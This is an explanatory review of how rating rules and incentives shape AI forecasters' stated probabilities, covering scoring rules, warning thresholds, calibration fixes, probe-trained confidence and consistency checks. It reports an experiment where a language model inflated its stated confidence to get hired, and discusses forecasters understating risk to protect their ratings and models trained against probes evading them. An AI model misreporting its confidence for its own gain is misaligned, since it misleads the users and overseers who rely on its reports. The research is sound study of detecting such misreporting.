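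The paper's appendix illustrates this with coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of flips will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always says 67%, another always says 33%, and an honest one says 50%, which is the right probability for anyone who hasn't seen the hidden coin. The appendix uses a logarithmic score, but the Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same ranking. The forecaster who guessed the hidden coin correctly averages 0.222, the honest one 0.250 and the other 0.333. Across both possibilities, the 67% and 33% forecasters each average 0.278, so the honest forecaster has the best expected score. But in a long enough series, the honest forecaster almost never comes first, because one of the other two has guessed the hidden coin correctly.

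Biased forecasts can distort a leaderboard even if no system gambles deliberately. If developers enter many systems with different biases, the top one will probably be one whose bias happened to suit the events of that period, and its score will overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models use gambling strategies themselves, partly because the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other.

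They recommend testing systems over several separate periods, each with a different forecast date, so that one election doesn't determine the results of every period. In the coin example, the honest forecaster would rank first half the time with two periods that have separate hidden coins, and about 89% of the time with ten. Users have reason to be more suspicious of a stated 90% from last season's winner than its score suggests.

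### Proper scores can still lead to different numbers

Forecasters trained on different proper scores can report different probabilities, even though all proper scores reward the same honest report in theory. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, researchers trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120b with five different proper scores as the reward and kept everything else the same, including the data and number of steps. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and discrimination, while the copy trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. The results differ because training stops before a model reaches the theoretical optimum, and each score penalizes errors more heavily in different parts of the probability scale.

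Mistakes in recording outcomes also make honesty less rewarding. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the recorded outcome, so a 0.1% forecast that someone wrongly marks as "yes" costs 6.9 points. Paleka and colleagues work out the best response if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a share η of outcomes is wrong. Among forecasters who report honestly but never go below some limit t or above 1 − t, the best limit is

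t = 2η / (1 + 2η).

An error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.0196, close to the 0.02 limit in Murphy's forecasting system, though the match may be a coincidence.

Timing can also affect reports, because a question such as "Will it happen by 31 December?" can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a forecaster who values earlier payoffs more has a reason to misreport, even under a proper score. If an early payoff is worth 10% more, the best report for a true belief of p is 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p), so a forecaster who believes 50% does best to report 52.4%. This distortion is small, but it would grow if a developer judged a system on whatever questions had resolved by its release date, since those would include too many that ended in "yes".

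### Rating a forecaster by its warnings

Institutions may rate a forecaster on its warnings instead of its probabilities, because false alarms are easy to count. How readily the forecaster warns then depends heavily on what they count. Suppose a system's estimates are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a missed event does users ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The system should then warn when its estimate is 0.091 or higher. The table compares that threshold with those produced by three other incentives.

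| What the system aims for | Warning threshold | Warnings that come true | Events without a warning | Users' average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost to users | 0.091 | 55% | 0.8% | 0.45 |
| At least 80% of warnings come true | 0.600 | 80% | 36% | 1.88 |
| No missed events | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Lowest cost, plus a private penalty of 5 per false alarm | 0.375 | 69% | 14% | 0.90 |

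If the system warns about everything above a threshold t, its average estimate for those cases is (1 + t)/2. The 80% rule requires this average to be at least 0.80, so t must be at least 0.60. At 0.60, the system gives no warning for events it rates between 0.091, the correct threshold, and 0.60. These account for 0.60² − 0.091², or about 35%, of all the events that happen. Users lose about four times as much as they would with the correct threshold, yet the system's rating improves from 55% to 80%.

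Counting only missed events creates the opposite problem, because a system that always warns never misses anything. Constant warnings do little harm in the table, where half of all the events happen. If every event had a 1% chance instead, users' average loss per case would be 0.99 with constant warnings and 0.10 with constant silence.

The last row adds a penalty that users don't bear. For example, the institution might downgrade the system after each false alarm, which the system treats as a loss of 5. A false alarm then counts as a loss of 6, so the system's threshold rises to 6/(6 + 10), or 0.375. It would no longer call the warehouse manager about a 12% chance of flooding, even though it still estimates 12%. Adding a penalty of 50 for each miss would restore the right threshold, because a miss is 10 times as bad for users as a false alarm. This is hard to arrange in practice because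 a false alarm leaves a record, while nobody may notice when a system could have given a warning and didn't.

A proper score on every probability avoids the threshold problem, since it doesn't depend on whether the system issued a warning. But an average Brier score, where lower is better, gives little credit for foreseeing rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark where half the events have a 50% chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can do no better than 50% on the others scores about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10. An institution that needs warnings of disasters might still prefer the first forecaster.

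### When the number changes to fit the decision

A forecaster under pressure not to warn can still publish an honest probability, but that probability will look inconsistent with its silence. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance of an event, publishes that figure, and gives no warning because of the private penalty. If the event happens, anyone who knows that the users' threshold is 9.1% can see that it should have warned them. Publishing 8% instead would make the silence look reasonable and would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0144.

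In weather forecasting, some published probabilities have followed from a decision about words. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 42 places in the United States over 14 months. The company's most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, which it made 4,930 times, but rain fell on only 5.5% of those occasions. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, and rain fell in 18.0% of cases. Most forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

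Bickel and Kim suggest that the company's software may be responsible. Its meteorologists chose a description, such as "partly cloudy" or "isolated thunder", instead of editing the probability directly. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated very different low probabilities as nearly equivalent. Incentives are another possible explanation, since people probably complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine.

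The forecasts that people rarely edited were also distorted. When forecasting eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, and its forecasts were less accurate than stating the average frequency of rain. People made the forecasts more accurate overall, even though their choices introduced the error in the low probabilities. An auditor who found that all of an AI forecaster's low probabilities were too high, or that it avoided certain numbers, should check the software around the model before concluding that the model was protecting its reputation.

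### Reputation and agreement with others

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) reviews decades of economic research on advisers who care about their reputations. In models by Ottaviani and Sørensen, the wish to appear well informed can make an adviser's messages less informative. Sobel's models show that an adviser may be more honest at first to build credibility. Concern for reputation can therefore make reports more or less informative, depending on what the audience takes as a sign of quality.

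If the audience treats agreement with other forecasters as a sign of reliability, reports will move towards the consensus. Suppose a forecaster receives the usual Brier penalty plus an equal penalty for the squared distance between its report and the consensus. Its best report is then halfway between the consensus and its own estimate, so a forecaster whose estimate is 60% when the consensus is 30% will report 45%. If several forecasters do this, averaging their reports will give less new information than the number of forecasters suggests.

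Language models can stay close to the consensus without any concern for reputation, because their prompts often include the market price. Dominus's comparison, in which no ForecastBench entry did significantly better than the price, fits either explanation. Paleka and colleagues propose giving systems the crowd's forecast and scoring only their advantage over it. A system that copied the crowd would then score zero. But if only the largest advantage won a prize, the incentive to exaggerate would return.

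### The case for ratings

Without a record of past forecasts, users can't tell a good forecaster from one that merely sounds confident. A rating based on probabilities can separate very different forecasters quickly. If events happen 80% of the time, a forecaster that always says 80% has about a 95% chance of a better Brier score after 25 questions than one that always says 50%. Small differences take much longer to detect. If the weaker forecaster says 75% instead, the better one leads only about three-quarters of the time after 100 questions, and it takes roughly 1,000 questions to be fairly sure which is better. *Who has the best probabilities?* similarly points out that the winner of a forecasting contest may simply be lucky.

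It also makes sense to count false alarms, because if people stop responding after too many of them, each one causes harm beyond the wasted effort. If every 40 false alarms lead people to ignore one correct warning, and a missed event has a cost of 10, this adds 0.25 to the cost of each false alarm and raises the correct threshold from 0.091 to 0.111. An institution that includes this effect in the agreed costs can still get the warnings it needs. A penalty of 5 would be justified only if one in every two false alarms had this effect.

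Intelligence services can rate a source's record separately from the content of its reports. NATO's system gives the source a letter from A to F for reliability and each piece of information a number from 1 to 6 for credibility. A reliable source can therefore pass on an unlikely claim without anyone treating the claim as proven or the source as poor. An F means there is no basis for judging the source, which is different from judging it unreliable. A rating of AI forecasters could likewise distinguish systems with short records from unreliable ones.

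### A language model with its reputation at stake

The closest published test of an AI protecting its own standing seems to be the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, which concerns a model's confidence that it can do a task rather than its forecast of an event. For each task in a series, a user can either do it herself or pay an AI agent a fixed fee to try, which the agent keeps even if it fails. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports one or the other. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she updates her opinion after each task. If she doesn't hire the agent, she learns nothing about how it would have done.

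Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not stable in a two-round version of this game. A user who believed every report was honest would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. In the last round, a self-interested agent has no future reputation to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task if that is enough to get it hired.

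A language model then played the agent and was told its true chance of success on each task, so a false report couldn't come from a poor estimate. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete.

The results suggest that the model was weighing the fee against its reputation. When the researchers made the present fee more important than the next one, false reports of high confidence increased by 12 to 16 percentage points, and the increase occurred near the point where the theory predicts a jump. The model also estimated its earnings from each report, and in 95% of the cases where these estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher one. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it.

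In a further experiment, the model estimated its own chance of correctly answering real multiple-choice maths questions. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Its confidence also became less useful for spotting errors. On average, it was 28.5 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points more confident inside it. Correcting the average overconfidence would not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

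This is good evidence that describing a reward can change a model's stated confidence. It is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because the researchers gave the model a role that rewarded exaggeration, and it may have treated the task as a game. A calculation also stood in for the user. The error went in that direction because the fee rewarded the agent for being hired. A forecaster that lost standing with every false alarm would have a reason to understate the chance of an event.

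### Scoring a model's trust in someone else

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on what happens when researchers tell a model that they will score its probabilities. In each round of a game, another participant drew a coloured chip and reported its colour, and the model had to state the probability that the report was true. The model didn't know that 80% of the reports were true. An answer of 0.5 meant that the report carried no information.

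The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, nobody scored the model's answer. In the second, the program scored each answer with a version of the Brier score but never revealed whether the report was true. In the third, it scored the answer and then revealed the truth. The clearest results come from GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, with low reasoning effort over 12 rounds:

| Rules | Stated reliability |
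|---|---|
| No score | About 0.81 |
| Score, truth hidden | 0.50 throughout |
| Score, truth revealed | Rises from 0.51 to 0.76 |

Announcing a score without giving any feedback moved the stated probability by about 0.3, even though the model had the same evidence. Other models reacted differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.5 as its answer less often when it was scored, and Claude Opus 5 never gave that answer under either rule.

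The change to 0.5 looks like caution, but it could also be the model's actual estimate. An answer of 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.75, while an answer of 0.81 scores 0.96 if the report is true and only 0.34 if it is false. However, if the model assigned equal probability to every level of reliability, its estimated chance of a true report would also be exactly 0.5. The rise to 0.76 fits this second explanation, because a forecaster who started from that assumption and updated correctly would reach about 0.75 by the last round. The experiment did not measure the model's estimate separately, so it can't show whether the score changed the estimate or only the answer.

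Small changes in wording also had large effects. An early version of the prompt told the model that hedging towards 0.5 would lower its score. The researchers removed that sentence after it moved the model's answer in one test session from 0.5 to 1.0. In the unscored game, a warning that reports "are not always accurate" made Luna give up on judging far more participants, instead of trusting each one a little less.

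The study mainly examined unequal treatment. With high reasoning effort, Luna answered 0.5 for 46% of participants described in the prompt as Black and 9% of those described as white. Scoring with revealed outcomes almost eliminated such gaps. In the last four rounds, the difference in stated reliability was below 0.02 for every model that played the full game. This supports using ratings, at least when the rater sees the outcomes and can update on them.

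The experiment differs in several ways from a forecaster protecting its own rating. The model rated someone else, and its own score didn't affect whether anyone would use it again. False alarms and misses counted equally. The "event" was whether a report about a chip was true, which involves none of the research that goes into a real forecast.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would give an AI forecaster the same evidence about an event under different rating rules, then ask it to state a probability and decide whether to warn. One group of prompts would mention no rating, and another would describe a proper score. A third would penalize false alarms by making the institution less likely to consult the system again after each one, and a fourth would penalize missed events in the same way. The two penalties push in opposite directions, so if the system's answers also shifted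 in opposite directions, it would be hard to explain the shifts as a reaction to longer or more serious prompts.

The researchers would also need an estimate that doesn't depend on the stated number. A language model processes text from left to right, so if the rating rule came after the evidence, the model's activations over the evidence would be the same in every group. A probe on those activations would give the same starting estimate for every group, and a second probe just before the answer could show whether the rule had changed that estimate.

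Suppose the system's starting estimate is 12%, and a penalty for false alarms keeps it from issuing a warning. If it still states 12%, the penalty has changed only its threshold for warning. If it states 7% and the second probe also reads 7%, the penalty has probably changed the estimate itself. If it states 7% but the second probe reads 12%, that would be the best evidence of misreporting, especially if the stated number rose above 12% when the penalty applied to misses instead.

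## What brings the report closer to the estimate, and how can a user check it?

A developer may want a forecaster's published numbers to fit outcomes, or may want the model to report its internal estimates. The developer can correct published numbers without changing the model, but usually has to train the model to change what it reports. A developer can achieve either goal without the other. For example, if a model understates every event's probability by 10 points, a correction can fix all its published forecasts while the model still produces numbers that are too low.

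### Correcting the published number

In Platt scaling, a common form of statistical correction, the developer uses past forecasts and outcomes to fit two constants, A and b, in

corrected odds = A × (stated odds)^b,

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. A curve through those two points has A = 0.352 and b = 0.732. If the model states 85% for a new answer, the stated odds are 5.67, the corrected odds are 1.25, and the corrected probability is 56%.

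In practice, a correction should be fitted to all the past forecasts, because two points can mislead. This curve lowers 30% to 16%, although the model's probabilities below 50% were already about right. Isotonic regression would avoid this mistake but needs more forecasts with known outcomes.

The system in *AIA Forecaster*, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, also ends with Platt scaling, but it moves forecasts in the opposite direction, away from 50%. Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge towards 50%, for example by stating 60% when 85% would be right. They think training on human ratings is the likely cause. Their example is probably more extreme than the usual case, because with A = 1, a curve that turned 60% into 85% would need b = 4.3 and would also turn 70% into 97%.

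Combining forecasts gives another reason to move them further from 50%. Suppose two agents start at even odds, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each reports 67%, so their average is also 67%, but the two pieces of evidence together imply odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

Since one of these systems was overconfident and the other too cautious, a developer can't reuse a correction fitted to someone else's forecaster, and should refit their own whenever the model changes. The most accurate forecast may also rely heavily on other people's forecasts. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the AIA Forecaster was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

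In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) replaced the curve with a 1-billion-parameter language model. This calibrator needs only the question and the stated forecast, so it works with commercial models whose activations outsiders can't access. It outputs a distribution over the event's probability. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread shows the calibrator's uncertainty about it.

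Outcomes alone don't determine how wide the calibrator's spread should be. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) have standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.20, but a single "yes" or "no" is equally likely under both because they have the same mean, 0.60. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator on human forecasts, using the disagreement among Metaculus forecasters and the movement of prices on the prediction market Polymarket.

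They trained it on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They report that its forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those from older corrections or from models fine-tuned for forecasting. It also helped on questions from Kalshi, another market.

Because the calibrator takes the question as input, it can change the order of the forecasts, which a rising curve can't do. But this makes it partly a forecaster. If it learned that bills rarely become law, it could lower every forecast about a bill, whatever evidence the first model had found. As Dai and colleagues point out, the calibrator's spread is also distinct from the first model's internal confidence, which the calibrator isn't given.

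None of these corrections changes the model that writes the forecast, which matters if the same model acts on its own number. Suppose a model is meant to escalate decisions when its confidence is below 75%. If it states 93% when its real chance is 70%, it will keep the decision instead of escalating it, even if the published number is correct. The developer would have to apply the threshold to the corrected number, outside the model.

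### Rewarding accurate confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains the model's stated confidence with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. The prompt in the OpenForesight experiments described the same scoring, shifted by one point. Under both, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the real chance that it is right.

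The point for a right answer is needed because, with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, this strategy could pay off even with the extra point. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0.

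Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs the model needed. The model's calibration error was 0.37 with an ordinary reward for right answers and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.1% with RLCR. On six other sets of questions, the ordinary reward raised the error from 0.40 before training to 0.46. RLCR lowered it to 0.21, though an average error of 21 percentage points is still large.

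*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that one combined reward makes accuracy and calibration interfere with each other. In the paper's method, DCPO, the model writes its answer and then its confidence. The reward for being right adjusts only how the model writes the answer, and a separate reward adjusts only how it writes the confidence.

The model tries each problem eight times. The target confidence for each attempt combines the share of all attempts that succeeded with whether that attempt succeeded. If six succeed and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for an incorrect one.

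On five maths tests, Qwen3-8B had an average calibration error of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8% with DCPO, compared with 0.139 and 56.5% with RLCR. Most of the improvement over RLCR was in accuracy. Damani and colleagues had lost less than 1 point of accuracy in their tests, so the interference may depend on the model or the training data. Ma and colleagues trained and tested within maths and within programming, so they did not test whether the benefit transfers to other subjects.

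DCPO's confidence reward also has a theoretical weakness, because it penalises the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper score. In the example with six successes, a model that couldn't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would earn the highest average reward by stating 0.875, the target for most attempts, although its real chance of being right is 0.75.

Both methods reward stated confidence for matching outcomes, not for matching an internal estimate. The model could earn the reward by reporting an estimate it already has, or by learning a new rule for producing numbers that score well. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a probe on the last layer of the ordinarily trained model had an AUROC of 0.55, while the RLCR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69. This suggests that RLCR did more than teach the model to report information the probe could already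 detect, though a probe on a middle layer might have done better.

### Training a model to state what a probe reads

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) takes a more direct approach, training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses so that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. A model that learns this perfectly will report its internal confidence faithfully, but the report will be inaccurate if the internal measure is wrong.

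A probe's estimate is a better target for stated confidence because researchers fit probes to outcomes. Miao and Ungar made stated confidence follow a probe by altering the model's activations while it ran. Fine-tuning can make such a change last, so users no longer need access to the activations.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning can bring stated confidence closer to a model's internal estimate, using eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%, although probes on seven of them separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. Cacioli fine-tuned the models to state the probe's number. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence then recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On two question sets not used in training,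 the AUROCs were 0.757 and 0.834.

Results were weaker at 70 billion parameters. Even after a second stage of training, Cacioli closed 66% of the gap only by reading the token probabilities of the possible confidence numbers. A user who saw only the written number would not get that benefit. Cacioli's reported calibration error of 0.042 came after Platt scaling, so fine-tuning did not remove the need for a correction.

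Xi and colleagues focused on calibration. They collected a model's answers, replaced the stated confidence in each with a probe's reading, and trained the model on the edited text. In one example, the model said with 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, when the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's reading was 66%, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place.

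The table compares the results for Qwen3-14B. All the training and corrections used the familiar trivia questions.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, familiar trivia | ECE, three new sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Original model, isotonic correction | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Trained on measured accuracy for each question | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Trained on the probe's reading for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
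| Trained on the average reading for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

The isotonic correction worked very well on familiar questions and much less well on new ones. The third row is more surprising. Measured accuracy was a better estimate of how often the model would be right than the probe's reading was, but it was a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's reading because it depends on information in the activations. Measured accuracy also varies for reasons the activations don't reflect, so the model can only memorise it question by question.

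This is some of the best evidence that training can bring internal information into the report. However, Xi and colleagues probed a finished reasoning model and then trained an earlier base version of it, so the trained model learned to report another model's internal signal, which may differ from its own. When they trained the probed model instead, the error on new questions was 0.135, nearly as low.

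The trained model also picks up the probe's mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong answer, the probe's average reading was 0.67, and the trained model stayed confident. When Xi and colleagues applied the probe to competition maths, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer on the right scale. These experiments used questions with known answers, and forecasting could require yet another scale.

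Training only the final confidence can leave it inconsistent with the confidence stated in the reasoning. Xi and colleagues also tested *ConfTuner* (2025), a method that trains the final confidence with a form of the Brier score. It ranked answers on the new sets better than their own method did, with a similar calibration error of 0.125. But when its responses also gave a confidence in the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases. This happened in only 0.1% of cases with the probe-trained model, because the researchers had edited both numbers.

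Training on decisions may help as well. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that training a model on labels that indicated only whether to answer or delegate also improved its stated confidence.

### Training a model to state its own consistency

An earlier experiment by Cacioli shows how such training can fail. Cacioli publicly registered the plan in advance, including which results would end the project. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question depended on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

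Cacioli followed a plan that kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This removed 893 questions, including almost all those that called for low confidence. The remaining examples mostly taught the model to state 95%. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, so the plan required Cacioli to stop.

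Cacioli then put the missing questions back. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a model trained on randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501. But the new model almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% at 95%, which gives a calibration error of about 0.18. Its accuracy was also 7.5 points lower than before training.

On a general-knowledge exam that was not part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but a change in answer format may explain much of this gain. The control gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions, so it can't show how much the format mattered. Cacioli calls the repair exploratory, and the evidence for it comes from one small model and one training run. The cause of the original failure is clearer and applies to forecasters too. A developer who removed failed forecasts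 from the training data would also remove the examples that teach low confidence.

### Can a probe still check a model trained on it?

Once a developer has trained a model to report a probe's readings, agreement between the report and the probe is no longer independent evidence that the report is honest. The training produced the agreement, and any errors in the probe now appear in both numbers.

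How much the training damages the probe probably depends on how the developer uses the probe. Xi and colleagues scored the answers once and then treated the scores as fixed text, so the model could not improve its results by changing its activations to suit the probe. The risk is greater if the probe keeps scoring the model's activations during training. Suppose the probe reads 20% and the model states 12%. A reward for agreement could close the gap by raising the stated number to 20%, or by changing the activations until the probe reads 12%.

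*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies this problem in training for safer and more honest behaviour. Its probes score new responses at every training step. The researchers either keep the probes fixed or update them as the model changes, then test whether the unwanted property is still detectable in the finished model. A forecasting developer could do something similar by fitting a new probe after training, to outcomes that neither the model nor the first probe had used. Behavioural checks would add evidence that doesn't depend on any probe.

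### Checks that need only questions and answers

Most users can't see a model's activations, but they can ask it logically related questions and check whether its forecasts contradict each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed this method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (ICLR 2025). Their program generates the questions, collects the forecasts, and measures any contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Users can check consistency before the outcomes are known, and the researchers found that it was correlated with accuracy.

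The warehouse forecaster's answers below are invented for illustration. Each stated percentage is an average over five separate conversations with the same evidence.

| Question or evidence | Answer | Implied chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Will the warehouse flood tonight? | 12% (range 10% to 13%) | 12% |
| Will it stay dry? | 80% | 20% |
| Will the river overflow? Will the warehouse flood if it does? If it doesn't? | 30%, 60%, 1% | 18.7% |
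| Original question, with a penalty for false alarms | 7% | 7% |
| Original question, with a penalty for misses | 13% | 13% |
| Record cited in the written analysis | 4 floods on 20 similar nights | 20% |

Repeating the question with the same evidence shows how much the answer varies by chance. New searches could change the estimate for good reasons, so the evidence has to stay fixed. Here the range is only 3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the larger differences in the table. Repetition can't reveal an error that every run shares.

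The forecasts of 12% for flooding and 80% for staying dry add up to 92%, when they should add up to 100%. If one-dollar contracts on the two outcomes were sold at those prices, a trader could buy both for 92 cents and be certain of an 8-cent profit. Raising each forecast by 4 points, to 16% and 84%, would lower the sum of their squared errors by 0.0032 whatever happened. The forecaster may lean towards low numbers for whichever event the question names. The check doesn't show whether 12%, 16% or 20% is closest to the true chance of flooding, and a forecaster that estimated 20% but consistently reported 12% and 88% would pass. Asking the two questions in separate conversations prevents the model from seeing its first answer and subtracting it from 100%.

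The answers to the linked questions imply a flood probability of 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.187. This check can expose a number that doesn't fit the forecaster's view of how the flood would happen. But the error could be in any of the four answers, and the conditional ones may be the least reliable.

The forecaster lowers its reported number when the prompt describes heavy penalties for false alarms, and raises it slightly when the penalties are for misses. The larger, downward shift suggests that the described penalties affect the report, but without another measure the user can't tell whether they changed the estimate or only the reported number. A forecaster that recognised the test could also keep its answer steady.

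The record in the analysis suggests 20%, but the model may have had an unstated reason to go lower, such as a new flood barrier. The user can ask whether it had one, although the model may invent a reason in reply.

Three of the checks give about 19% or 20%, which is good reason to doubt the reported 12%. They don't prove that the model has an internal estimate of 20%, because its answers to related questions are also reports. The doubt affects the decision to call the manager only if the warning threshold lies between 12% and 20%.

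Users should apply these checks to the model's raw numbers where they can, because correcting those numbers can create contradictions. If a model gives three mutually exclusive outcomes a chance of one-third each, its chances add up to 100%. Platt scaling with A = 1 and b = 2 turns each into one-fifth, so the published chances add up to only 60%.

### A report that keeps the parts separate

A useful report would record the probability, the costs, the threshold and the warning on separate lines. For the warehouse, it might look like this:

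| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Water enters the warehouse before 6 a.m. |
| Model's probability | 12%, average of five runs, range 10% to 13% |
| Corrected probability | 14%, from a curve fitted to last year's forecasts |
| Costs | False alarm 1, missed flood 10, set by the manager |
| Threshold | 9.1% |
| Warning | Yes, because 14% is above 9.1% |
| Unresolved checks | The "stay dry" question implies 20% |

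The system should ask the model for the probability before anyone tells it how bad each kind of error would be, because Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities changed when the prompt included a decision. An ordinary program can then calculate the threshold and compare it with the corrected probability. If the manager later decides that a missed flood is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 16.7% and the system withdraws the warning, but both probabilities stay the same.

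The checks in the example take 35 runs instead of one (seven prompts with five runs each), and each run of a forecasting agent may include several searches. A user could save the full set for forecasts close to the threshold. Someone also has to set the costs, which is hard when the possible losses include lives. Choosing a threshold directly may feel easier, but it still implies a cost ratio.

The format also makes the message harder to read. A manager woken at night doesn't need the whole table, so the call could give the corrected probability and the threshold in one sentence, with the full record available in the morning. If the threshold is visible, anyone who wants to avoid a warning can also see exactly how low the probability has to be, so the institution should keep and score every probability, including those that led to no warning.
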